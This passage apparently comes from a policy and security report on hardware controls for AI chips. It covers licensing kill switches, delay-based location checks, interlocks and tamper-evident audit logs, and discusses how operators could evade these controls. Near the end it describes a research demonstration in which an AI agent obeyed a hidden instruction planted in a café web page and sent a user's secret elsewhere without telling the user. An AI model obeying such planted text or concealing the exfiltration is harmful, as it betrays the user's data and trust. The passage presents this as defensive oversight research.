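Every renewal also sends data out of the building. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per chip, which is consistent with 1,000 blocks per chip; 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. Operators of data centres with no outside connection may object, because outsiders can't tell a random nonce from encrypted data. If a dishonest manufacturer rigged the blocks to hide data in their nonces, 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day, could leak 140 gigabytes of model weights in about six weeks.

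Petrie suggests coping with a lost connection by issuing licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. But a long licence doesn't help if the power fails too, because every block restarts with an allowance of zero. A storm that cut both power and communications could leave an entire data centre idle after the electricity came back.

The firmware design can avoid this by storing several licences. An owner who expects the authoriser to stop signing could then stockpile them. Petrie proposes that the authoriser issue more licences only after the chip has attested that it used the earlier ones. That limits the stockpile, but any reserve that can cover a long outage can also delay a shutdown by the same amount.

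The right licence length depends on the licence's purpose. A month would often be acceptable for chips at risk of smuggling, because a diverted chip is most valuable if it can be used for years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes licensing as a way to pause AI development, which would require much shorter licences and burden everyone with frequent renewal.

### Who controls the switch

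The main objection to licensing is that someone could use the off-switch to do harm. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 post by NVIDIA's security chief, says the company's GPUs are in medical scanners and air-traffic systems. It calls a hardwired kill switch a permanent flaw and a gift to hackers, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

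The part of this argument about secret controls does not apply to a public licensing law, but the rest does. Thousands of blocks remove the single point of failure on the chip, but they all depend on the authoriser's keys, which an attacker could steal or destroy.

One defence against key theft is to require a quorum of signers, as for firmware updates. Another is to use a different key for each batch of chips, so that one stolen key unlocks only one batch. Petrie wants to prevent attackers from unlocking 10,000 or more chips, so each batch should be smaller than that. A million chips would need over 100 keys, and because each key is part of the circuit, every new one would require a change to the manufacturing masks. Separate keys also add little protection if the authoriser keeps them all in the same place.

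Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of keys in several locations in case the originals are destroyed. Each backup gives a thief another target, but one stolen key is not enough if a quorum of keys is required.

Quorums are less helpful against a signer who refuses to sign. This matters more for licences than for firmware, because a chip can keep running without a firmware update but stops without a valid licence. In the earlier example, two rival states hold two keys each and a neutral body holds the fifth. The 4-of-5 rule that suits firmware would, for licences, let either state shut down all the chips, including its rival's. Under a 3-of-5 rule, neither state could do that alone, but one state and the neutral body could license chips that the other state believed were breaking the treaty. Licences and firmware updates therefore probably need different quorums.

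The manufacturer is a poor choice of authoriser because it has a conflict of interest. Petrie notes that it may not want the bad publicity of refusing its own customers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that government officials could use hardware controls to hold back commercial competitors or deny computing power for political reasons, and concludes that no single government, vendor or regulator should control enforcement. It also cites the researcher Lennart Heim's observation that even allied countries might avoid chips with a remote off-switch.

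CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that China's internet regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in NVIDIA's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that the backdoor existed. A real, publicly announced kill switch would presumably put off more buyers than a suspected one.

The proposed safeguards protect fairly well against theft and accidents, but much less against political misuse, because the scheme is designed to let the authoriser refuse a licence. Whether a buyer should accept that risk depends on what other chips it can buy. Petrie suggests that licensing might let manufacturers sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude, and those customers would gain. An ally that can already buy unrestricted chips would only lose, and has good reason to refuse licensed chips for hospitals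 and other essential services.

### Draft laws in 2026

American legislators have considered requiring licences in the chip, but the bill closest to passing, the Chip Security Act, doesn't do so. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, planned a bill to track exported chips and to stop chips from booting if they lacked a proper licence under export controls. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, concentrates on tracking. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an earlier version would have required officials to assess whether chips needed further mechanisms, including a kill switch or a way to reduce their performance.

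*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered for the annual defence bill, is more cautious. It states that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the act, describes this as an explicit ban. That is an overstatement, because the clause doesn't forbid the Secretary from requiring such a mechanism. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland, 4 December 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the final defence package, which Congress had yet to pass.

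Another bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the House in July, has a similar-sounding aim but would apply to companies that run the most powerful AI systems. They would have to maintain the ability to shut down their own models and obey emergency orders from the Department of Homeland Security, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. The government would have no switch of its own. This could work with a company that obeys the law, but it would have no effect on smuggled chips.

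Foster has returned to the original idea. In November 2026, Infobae reported that he would propose a stricter law the following year, requiring a licence to operate advanced processors. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Infobae didn't report who would sign the licences or how long they would last. A law that took effect within a year or two would have to rely on firmware checks at first, because chips with security blocks could not be ready in time.

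## Limiting where chips run and which chips may work together

A licence lets an authoriser stop a chip, but it doesn't show where the chip is or which other chips it is working with. A smuggler could keep renewing a licence issued to an approved buyer, and a company could combine chips from many small approved purchases into one large cluster. Location checks could expose the smuggler, and encrypted networks could limit the size of the cluster. Location checks are much closer to everyday use, because recent NVIDIA GPUs already hold the signing key that the checks need.

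### Measuring distance by delay

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate a chip. The signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The usual proposal relies instead on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. O'Gara and colleagues describe a challenge and response, which could work like this:

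1. The server sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its attestation key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer, checks the signature and calculates how far away the chip could be.

If the round trip takes time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the distance *d* can be at most

*d* ≤ *vt* / 2

Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server were in Kuala Lumpur, this would show that the chip is not in China, because even Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 kilometres away.

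The chip is usually much nearer than the limit because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond of signing adds 100 kilometres to the limit. The server can subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could possibly sign. Otherwise, an attacker who sped up the chip could make it seem closer than it is.

These delays matter more near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a server there would need an answer in under two milliseconds, including the time to sign it. The number of landmarks matters too. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a method that identifies a chip by its physical characteristics instead of a key, for use on rented GPUs that don't offer attestation. The method located a B200 to within 79 kilometres in an area with many landmarks,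 but located an older V100 only to within 298 kilometres because the nearest reliable landmark was farther away.

### Why a chip can't seem nearer

An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but making it seem nearer is much harder. The operator can't prepare the answer early, because the nonce is unpredictable. A computer next to the landmark can't answer for the chip either, because it doesn't have the private key. It would have to forward the challenge to the real chip and wait for the reply, which takes at least as long as sending the challenge directly.

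This reasoning fails if someone has copied the chip's key, since any computer near the landmark could then answer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests sealing the accelerator and a guarantee processor in a tamper-responsive enclosure. It estimates one to two years for development and another year to manufacture the devices and fit them to existing chips.

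The distance limit also depends on the assumed signal speed. Radio links and hollow-core fibres carry signals at close to 300,000 kilometres per second, which raises the limit for a 10-millisecond answer from 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres. The check in Kuala Lumpur would still rule out China, but a designer facing a well-funded smuggler should use the higher speed for every check.

A slow response proves very little about a chip's location, because a chip in Malaysia with a poor connection can take as long to respond as one in China. The rule therefore has to require each chip to prove that it is near an approved landmark. Honest owners with unreliable networks will sometimes fail this check.

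Using several landmarks narrows the area. O'Gara and colleagues cite software that combines several distance estimates to find the most likely location. This works well if the operator cooperates, but an operator who delayed only some of the replies could shift the estimate. It is safer to treat each measurement only as a maximum distance and take the area where the circles overlap. Extra delay can then enlarge that area, but the chip will still be inside it.

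### What location checks miss

A location check only works if the chip responds, and a chip in a warehouse or in a data centre with no outside connection will not. Transformer describes a typical smuggling route: a shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports GPUs legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the company disappears. Some of these shipments contain 10,000 GPUs. With weekly checks, the authorities would learn within about a week that the chips had stopped responding. They could then investigate and block further sales, but they would need a licence scheme to stop the missing chips from working.

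Many chips may never enter a tracking scheme, because a regulator can't ask an unknown owner to install an update. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million to a named company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of these 4.5 million chips may be lawful.

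Location checks also miss remote use. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and the chips will pass every location check because they haven't moved. Dealing with this requires rules for cloud companies. According to Eastland, the US Commerce Department took a first step in November 2026 towards keeping Chinese firms off clusters that could train advanced models.

### Controlling which chips can communicate

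Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange partial results. Restricting this exchange could limit the size of a training run even when every chip is in an approved location.

Petrie and Aarne propose limiting which chips may work together by using an interlock, a component through which all data entering or leaving an accelerator must pass. It encrypts all outgoing data and gives the key only to approved accelerators. An owner could still plug in extra chips, but those chips couldn't read the data they received. The interlock doesn't depend on the accelerator's own firmware, so auditors could concentrate on a smaller device.

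The interlock could be part of the accelerator's silicon, a small chip beside it, part of its HBM or a separate device on the network. The closer the interlock is to the compute cores, the more data it has to handle. On an H100, HBM carries about 3,000 gigabytes per second, NVLink 900 and PCIe 128.

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card a promising place to start, because a manufacturer could replace it without redesigning the accelerator. Modern cards can already encrypt up to 100 gigabytes per second, and Amazon uses its Nitro cards to isolate virtual machines. The main weakness is that NVLink traffic doesn't go through the network card, so the card could control connections between racks but not among the 72 GPUs within a Rubin rack. That may be enough to enforce a rule about training runs that use tens of thousands of chips. Large cloud companies would also have to replace some of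 their custom network equipment, which Petrie and Aarne expect to be costly.

Setting up a cluster takes seven steps:

1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which others, and gives each device's unique identity.
2. The guarantee processor at each device reads this plan and lists the devices to which it needs to send data.
3. It obtains their public keys. It can request them from an outside authority, which may refuse or set limits on bandwidth and time, or look them up in a local table.
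4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session key and can check that the sender also has approval.
7. The recipient loads the key into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

The choice in step 3 determines who controls the cluster. An outside authority would see the layout of every cluster before work started, which would help verify a treaty but could reveal commercially sensitive plans. With a local table, nobody has to approve each cluster, so the guarantee processor's rules must include any limit on cluster size. The manufacturer would normally supply the table. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table, so others can check whether the tables agree.

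The check in step 6 shouldn't be optional. Anyone can encrypt a session key with a recipient's public key, and the seven steps don't require the sender to sign it. Without a signature or other proof of the sender's identity, an outsider could impersonate an approved device and send false data.

Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI jobs often send the same data to many chips. A cluster of 1,000 devices needs 1,000 session keys, whereas a separate key for every pair would take 499,500. But an attacker who broke into one device could read data from every device that sends to it and forge messages from those senders. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a record of their earlier messages with their private keys, which would expose forgeries later. Any network switch that performs calculations on the data would also need its own guarantee processor,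 since it has to decrypt the data first.

### The cost of encryption and the way out

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of its computing power. They allow 50 operations per byte for the encryption and another 25 for the tag, and compare the total with the chip's peak of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second:

(900 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4%

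By the same method, encrypting all HBM traffic would take about 11%. This is only a rough guide to the size of the extra hardware, because the H100 reaches its peak when multiplying matrices, and its matrix circuits aren't suited to AES. The interlock would need its own encryption circuits. The AES circuit in Xuan and colleagues' 2026 paper uses 165 picojoules per 16 bytes. At that rate, encrypting 900 gigabytes per second would use about 9 watts, or 1.3% of an H100's 700 watts, not counting the tags, so the extra power looks manageable.

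The effect on speed could be larger, as the slowdown from Blackwell's NVLink encryption suggests. Preparing encryption pads in advance would hide some of the delay. If the interlock still can't keep up, Petrie and Aarne suggest checking a random sample of the traffic for tampering.

A cluster also has to send its results out, and an owner could use that connection to link two clusters. Limiting its bandwidth would make this slow. One full set of updates for a 70-billion-parameter model is 140 gigabytes, which would take 140 seconds to send at a limit of one gigabyte per second, compared with less than half a second over NVLink. That delay would severely slow a training run that exchanges updates at every step. It would have much less effect on a method that exchanges them every few hours, so the authoriser would have to tighten the limit as training methods improved.

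Blackwell's existing encryption doesn't limit how many GPUs a tenant can connect, because it wasn't designed to. The interlock exists only as a design, and it would need a sealed enclosure to stop an owner from bypassing it with a cable.

### What Fleet Intelligence can prove

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced an optional GPU monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a software agent on the host computer that sends data such as temperature, power use and errors to NVIDIA's cloud service. The agent can't change how the GPUs work. TRT World reported that month that the software would also estimate a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers.

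The service can obtain signed evidence of a GPU's identity and firmware, daily or on demand. According to NVIDIA's May 2026 description, this works on Blackwell and Rubin but not on Hopper. The H100, a Hopper GPU, can sign attestation reports, so the restriction seems to come from the service, not the chip.

The evidence for location is less clear. NVIDIA's May description doesn't mention measuring delays. It says customers can group machines by "compute zone", and NVIDIA's *Usage*, part of the agent's manual, shows that the zone is an optional label the operator enters. The operator can also stop the agent or remove a machine from the service with a single command.

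Suppose an operator moves some Blackwell servers from Malaysia to China, keeps them connected to the service and leaves the label unchanged. The daily attestation will still pass, because the chips and their firmware are genuine. A delay check from a Malaysian landmark or a visit to the site in Malaysia would expose the move.

| Mechanism | What the hardware provides | What depends on software or people |
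|---|---|---|
| Attestation through Fleet Intelligence | Signed identity and firmware measurements on Blackwell and Rubin | The operator has to keep the agent running |
| Compute zone label | Nothing | The operator enters the location |
| Delay check | A signed answer that a distant chip can't return too quickly | Someone has to run the landmarks and respond when a chip is silent |
| Licence that depends on location (proposed) | The chip stops when the licence runs out | The authoriser decides whether to renew it |
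| Interlock (proposed) | Unapproved chips can't read the data | The authority or a stored rule determines which chips to approve |

NVIDIA has made participation less voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November 2026 that cloud providers in the region had to enrol to become official partners, who get preferred access to chips. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. NVIDIA also said it would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

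The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's estimate. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, NVIDIA hasn't disclosed any penalties for companies that fail to comply. It could presumably refuse to sell them more chips, which would worry a growing cloud company but not a shell company that planned to buy only once.

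### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of the House version. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

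As Eastland notes, Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century, so the agreement to include the act in this year's package means it will probably become law.

The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced chips sold abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The choice between tracking and inventory monitoring could matter a great deal, because a list of chips with locations entered by the operator might count as inventory monitoring but would be much easier to falsify than a delay check.

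The sponsors argue that existing controls are failing. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that China is trying to evade them. After an investigation, his committee concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted NVIDIA chips to develop its model. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. If diversion happens on that scale, checking buyers only at the time of sale is not enough.

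In a July 2025 letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other industry groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated. They also warned that the act might cost too much and still fail to achieve its aims.

Their doubt about basic feasibility now looks weak. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports a rudimentary but successful prototype of delay-based checks on H100s. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Research from the institute put the cost of the firmware update at under $1 million.

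The industry has a better case on reliability and timing. A prototype is little evidence of how well the checks would work on hundreds of thousands of chips, some of them held by people trying to defeat the system. The 2025 bill allowed 180 days for implementation, and critics replied that major changes to a chip take two to three years. Petrie's response, according to Transformer, is that NVIDIA's processors already contain the necessary key. The institute thought a systematic rollout could take as little as six months, which would leave almost no time for problems before the 180-day deadline.

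Tracking could also reduce sales, because foreign buyers may distrust tracked chips and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Many customers would probably accept a location check because Huawei's chips are less capable, but the risk of losing them will grow as the alternatives improve.

### The backdoor dispute

When the Chinese regulator questioned NVIDIA about backdoors, it also asked about location features and whether they could give the US a hidden way into secure systems. NVIDIA denies this too. When it announced its monitoring service in December 2025, it said its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology.

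A publicly documented delay check isn't a backdoor. The chip only has to sign a random number, which doesn't expose the customer's data or let anyone shut the chip down. NVIDIA has also released the agent's source code, so customers can see what it collects.

This doesn't fully answer the regulator's concern. Because the GPU's security firmware is closed, a buyer has to trust that an update which adds a location check adds nothing else. Publishing the code for the check and letting outsiders review it would help. Some governments may still object to an American company knowing where their chips are, which publishing the code would not resolve.

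## Building an audit log that cannot be quietly altered

A location check shows where a chip is at one moment, and an attestation report shows which firmware it is running. An inspector who arrives six months later also needs a log of what the chip did in between, and the operator who stores that log may have an incentive to alter it.

Suppose a chip records every training job and the operator wants to hide one. The operator could:

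- edit the entry, for instance by changing 5,000 GPUs to 50;
- delete the latest entries, so that the log seems to end before the job began;
- restore an old copy of the whole log, complete with its valid signature, and present it as current (rollback);
- keep two versions and show the inspector the innocent one (a split view);
- stop the chip from recording the job at all.

Cryptography can expose everything on this list except the last item, since a job that never reached the log leaves nothing to check.

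### Chaining the entries

The simplest protection is a hash chain. Each entry *D*ₙ gets a chain value that also depends on the value before it:

*Y*ₙ = H(*Y*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *D*ₙ)

Editing entry 10 changes every chain value from the tenth onwards, so anyone who saved one of those values will notice. But computing a hash requires no secret, so an operator who controls the log can edit entry 10 and recalculate the chain values. A reader who saved none of the original values can't tell.

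Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, added a secret key that changes after every entry. The logging machine first agrees on a key *A*₀ with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry it then does three things:

1. It calculates the chain value *Y*ₙ.
2. It uses the current key *A*ₙ to calculate a tag for *Y*ₙ, which nobody can produce without that key.
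3. It replaces the key with its hash, *A*ₙ₊₁ = H(*A*ₙ), and erases the old one.

An attacker who breaks in after entry 1,000 finds only the key for entry 1,001. The hash function can't feasibly be reversed, so the attacker can't recover the earlier keys or forge tags for earlier entries. The trusted machine still has *A*₀ and can recalculate every key to check the log.

The attacker can still delete the last 50 entries, but can't write a valid replacement for entry 951 or a valid closing entry there, because the key for that position is gone. The log then ends without a valid closing entry, which should make an inspector suspicious. Deletion is easier to hide if the inspector relies only on the latest tag. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier logger that stored all its tags unprotected, so an attacker could delete recent entries and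 present an older tag as the newest. The paper's own logger, Nitro, keeps a running tag in memory and encrypts any copy it saves to disk.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that their method can't stop attackers who control the logging machine from writing whatever they like from then on. It also can't prevent deletion, and can reveal it only if the logging machine eventually contacts the trusted one.

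Another drawback is that the trusted machine can forge entries, since it can calculate every key. A company that audits its own computers can accept this, but under a treaty the verifier could frame the prover. Signatures avoid this. The chip can generate a new key pair each day, sign the new public key with the old private key, and then erase the old private key. It should generate these keys at random. If it derived them from a secret in its fuses, which it can't erase, anyone who read the fuses could recalculate every earlier key.

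### A Merkle tree by hand

A hash chain is slow to check. Crosby and Wallach (2009) calculated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that proving a single event belonged to a log of 80 million events might take an 800-megabyte extract from the chain. Their prototype needed 3 kilobytes because it arranged the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two below it.

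As a small example, suppose four entries record how many hours each job ran: 12, 8, 30 and 21. A toy hash function multiplies an entry by 7, adds 1 and keeps the last two digits. To combine two hashes, it multiplies the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adds the results and again keeps the last two digits.

```
              45
            /    \
          54      69
         /  \    /  \
       85   57  11   48
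       |    |   |    |
       12   8   30   21
```

The chip signs the top hash, 45, together with the number of entries. The result, called the signed head, commits the chip to the whole log.

To prove that the third job ran for 30 hours, the operator supplies the entry and two hashes, 48 and 54. The inspector hashes 30 to get 11, combines 11 with 48 to get 69, and combines 54 with 69 to get 45, which matches the signed head. If the operator had changed the entry to 3 hours, the same steps would give 76.

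A log with two-digit hashes would be easy to forge, because many entries would share the same hash, so a real log uses 256-bit hashes. It also adds one prefix to entries and another to pairs of hashes before hashing them, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. A billion entries fit in a tree with 30 levels, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. The proof therefore takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

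The operator can also use the tree to prove that the log has only grown. Suppose the log above gains three more entries. The old tree becomes the left half of the new one, so the operator only has to supply the hash of the right half. The inspector combines the old head, 45, with that hash and checks that the result is the new head. Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes, but for a billion entries this consistency proof never takes more than 31. An operator who had edited or removed an old entry couldn't produce a valid proof.

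Certificate Transparency uses such trees on the public internet. Its logs record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so a website's owner can spot one issued without permission. A log returns a signed timestamp for each submission, and whoever holds the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. The long-term aim is for browsers to refuse unlogged certificates, which gives issuers a strong reason to log every certificate.

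### Counters and witnesses

A consistency proof helps only readers who kept an earlier log head. A new inspector has none to compare against, so the operator could present last month's log, with its valid signature, as the current one.

A hardware counter that can only count up would reveal when the operator presents an old copy of the log. Each time the chip signs a head, it raises the counter and signs the new value with the head. To check the log, the inspector sends a nonce, and the chip signs it together with the counter's current value. If the counter stands at 9,000 and the last head in the log has 8,200, the log is an old copy. The chip also has to store its latest head, or the operator could feed it an old log and have it continue from there.

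Fuses would run out too quickly to serve as this counter. If each new head used one fuse and the log produced a head every hour, the 2,000 or so antifuses in Petrie's licence design would last about 83 days. Rewritable memory would last longer, but the operator must not be able to overwrite it.

If the chip signs only one head for each counter value, the operator can't obtain two conflicting heads with the same value. But an attacker who extracts the signing key can sign any head with any counter value, and the inspector then needs help from outside the chip.

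Laurie, Messeri and Stradling concede in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that a dishonest log can escape their checks by showing different clients different versions, so users have to trust each log. Crosby and Wallach rely on auditors who exchange the heads they receive and demand consistency proofs between those heads. At least one auditor has to be honest, and someone has to audit every head, because tampering under an unaudited head goes unnoticed.

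Witnesses make this more systematic. A witness is an outside party that remembers the last head it approved and co-signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Readers reject heads with too few co-signatures. If readers require *k* signatures from *n* witnesses, two conflicting heads can both pass only if at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses sign both. With five witnesses, an operator who wants both heads to pass must corrupt at least one witness if readers require three signatures, and at least three if they require four. However, requiring four makes the log unusable when two witnesses are offline.

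For a treaty, each state could run some of the witnesses. The witnesses would receive only heads and a few hashes, which would reveal how often the log grows but nothing about the jobs. Readers would still have to get the latest head from the witnesses, because the co-signatures on an old head remain valid.

Witnessing is possible even for a data centre with no outside connection. Schneier and Kelsey suggested reading a shortened hash of about 20 digits over the telephone. They acknowledged that this is too short to stop an attacker who can prepare two versions of the log with the same shortened hash in advance, as a hostile operator could. A full 256-bit hash takes up to 78 digits, which is tedious to read out but practical once a day.

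### Where the key and counter should sit

Protecting a log from alteration does not help if the signer records false information. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, describes a system that seals records of what AI agents did, and admits that whoever holds its signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. An accelerator must therefore keep the key out of the host's reach and send events to the signer without passing them through the host, which could change or omit them before they are signed.

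| Place | What it can observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator's security processor | Jobs inside the chip | On NVIDIA's GPUs the firmware is closed, and a flaw in it could expose the key |
| Guarantee processor with an interlock | All data entering or leaving the accelerator | Exists only as a design |
| Network card | Traffic between machines | Misses NVLink, and so most work within a rack |
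| Separate device | Whatever other components send it | The host can leave events out |

The key and counter should be on the same chip. If they were on separate chips, an attacker could intercept the messages between them and replay an old counter value. The log entries can be stored on ordinary disks because the hashes expose any change, but the operator can still destroy the entries.

The guarantee processor looks like the best place for the log when the hardware has to restrict what its owner can do, because data can't bypass it and it is simple enough to audit. Until one exists, a network card could usefully log traffic between racks. For a hospital that rents GPUs, a log service inside a CPU's trusted execution environment is probably enough.

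Logs often omit events even when nobody is trying to hide anything. NovaFabric captured every expected call to models and tools in ten test scenarios, but only about 65% of the evidence the scenarios should have produced, because it didn't yet cover some kinds of event. Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, tested seven sets of logging rules against 164 published attacks on operating systems. Even the best set recorded an average of only 15.4% of an attack's system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system). Five of the seven recorded nothing for more than 40% of the attacks.

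Loggers also drop entries when they can't keep up. Zhao and colleagues found that under heavy load the systems they compared with Nitro lost between 31% and 98% of their entries. An operator could exploit this by flooding the log before starting a forbidden job. A logger that falls behind should delay the work it is logging instead of dropping entries.

### When the power fails

A computer usually holds new data in memory before writing it to permanent storage. If the power fails in that interval, the log entry is lost even though the event took place. An operator with physical access can cause this deliberately by running a job and then cutting the power.

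*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measured how much closing this gap slows a prototype that logs each decision of a filter for AI requests. The prototype returns a signed receipt that shows whether the log entry has reached permanent storage. With four workers on an Apple laptop-class processor, returning the receipt before the entry was stored took 0.14 milliseconds and allowed about 27,000 requests per second, while waiting for storage took 16 milliseconds and allowed about 242.

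Extra workers didn't help, because the prototype stores entries one at a time to keep them in order. Each write took about 4 milliseconds, so each entry waited about 16 milliseconds with four workers and 32 with eight. If one write stored 100 entries and took little longer, the same machine could store about 24,000 entries per second, with each entry waiting a few milliseconds.

A power cut can also leave the log and the counter out of sync. A safe order is to store the entry, raise the counter and only then allow the action. If the power fails between the first two steps, the log is one entry ahead, and the chip can raise the counter when it restarts. If the log is behind the counter, at least one entry is missing.

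Without such a rule, an accidental crash can look like tampering, because it can destroy integrity data that was still in memory and cause the log to fail its check. Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022), in *HARDLOG*, criticise existing tamper-evident loggers for this reason. Frequent false alarms would make it easier for a dishonest operator to blame real tampering on a crash.

### What hardware-assisted loggers cost

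Ahmad and colleagues' HardLog system sends log entries to a separate device that lets the host add entries but not change or delete them. Writing each entry immediately would be too slow. In their tests, storing 512 bytes over USB took 90 microseconds, while storing a megabyte took 4.4 milliseconds, so large batches moved 41 times as much data per second. HardLog therefore waits for entries to be stored only before critical events, such as starting a program or changing its permissions. Other entries reach the device within 15 milliseconds. Programs such as web servers and databases slowed by an average of 6.3%.

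Fifteen milliseconds may not be short enough. Ahmad and colleagues considered it safe because the best known attack needed hundreds of milliseconds to erase its traces, but Gandhi and colleagues later showed that a simple attack on their machine took about 5 milliseconds.

OmniLog copies each log entry into memory that the CPU isolates from the operating system before it allows the event to happen. It writes the entries to disk later, and it intercepts shutdowns and resets to save any entries still in memory. While recording all system calls, it slowed programs by an average of only 3.2% on an Arm computer and 3.6% on an x86 one. But it can't intercept a sudden power cut, which would erase any entries not yet on disk. To prevent this, a chip that has to restrain its operator would need its own reserve of power, as the flexHEG memo proposed, or would have to delay each action until its entry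 is in permanent storage.

These overheads are encouraging, but both systems were built to protect company computers from outside attackers. They assume that the operating system reports events accurately until an attacker takes it over, and HardLog's threat model excludes physical attacks. An accelerator's owner may control the operating system from the first day, so there may never be a period of accurate reporting. In that case, the event recorder has to be in hardware that the owner doesn't control.

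### No entry, no release

The best answer to omission is to make the log entry a condition of the action. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built and tested such a system, called CORDE. It runs an AI agent on an H100 in confidential mode. Data from a user's prompt can leave the protected environment only after a matching entry is in the log:

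1. The agent software labels everything that it derives from the user's prompt.
2. Before any of this leaves, the software sends the log service an entry with the user's identity, the exact contents, the recipient and the reason.
3. The log service gives the entry the next number in that user's sequence, commits it and sends a confirmation.
4. The agent software releases exactly the data in the entry, to the recipient named there.

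If the log service can't commit the entry, the data stays inside.

In one demonstration, a user told the agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address, and the agent obeyed without telling the user. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but the user could find the outgoing request in the log, with the secret in it.

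Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE's performance on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks through simulated services such as Amazon and Spotify. They ran 723 tasks with and without CORDE's logging, both times in confidential mode. The average time per task rose 0.44% with logging, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. An average task made 18.5 calls to outside services, and each log entry took 43 milliseconds, so logging took about 0.8 seconds per task, or 0.52% of the task's time. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services matched an entry in the log.

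The percentage is small mainly because the model was slow. If it had finished each task in 15 seconds, the same 0.8 seconds would have added about 5%. That would still be acceptable for most agents, but the method is far too slow for the links between GPUs. During a 43-millisecond wait, an H100's NVLink could carry about 39 gigabytes, nearly half of what its HBM holds. An interlock could apply the rule to finished models and other results leaving a cluster, but it would have to log internal traffic in large batches.

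CORDE runs its log on three machines, each in its own CPU trusted execution environment. They handled about 880 entries per second, which Shiina and colleagues estimate is enough for roughly 7,300 agents working at once.

### Tying the service to one log

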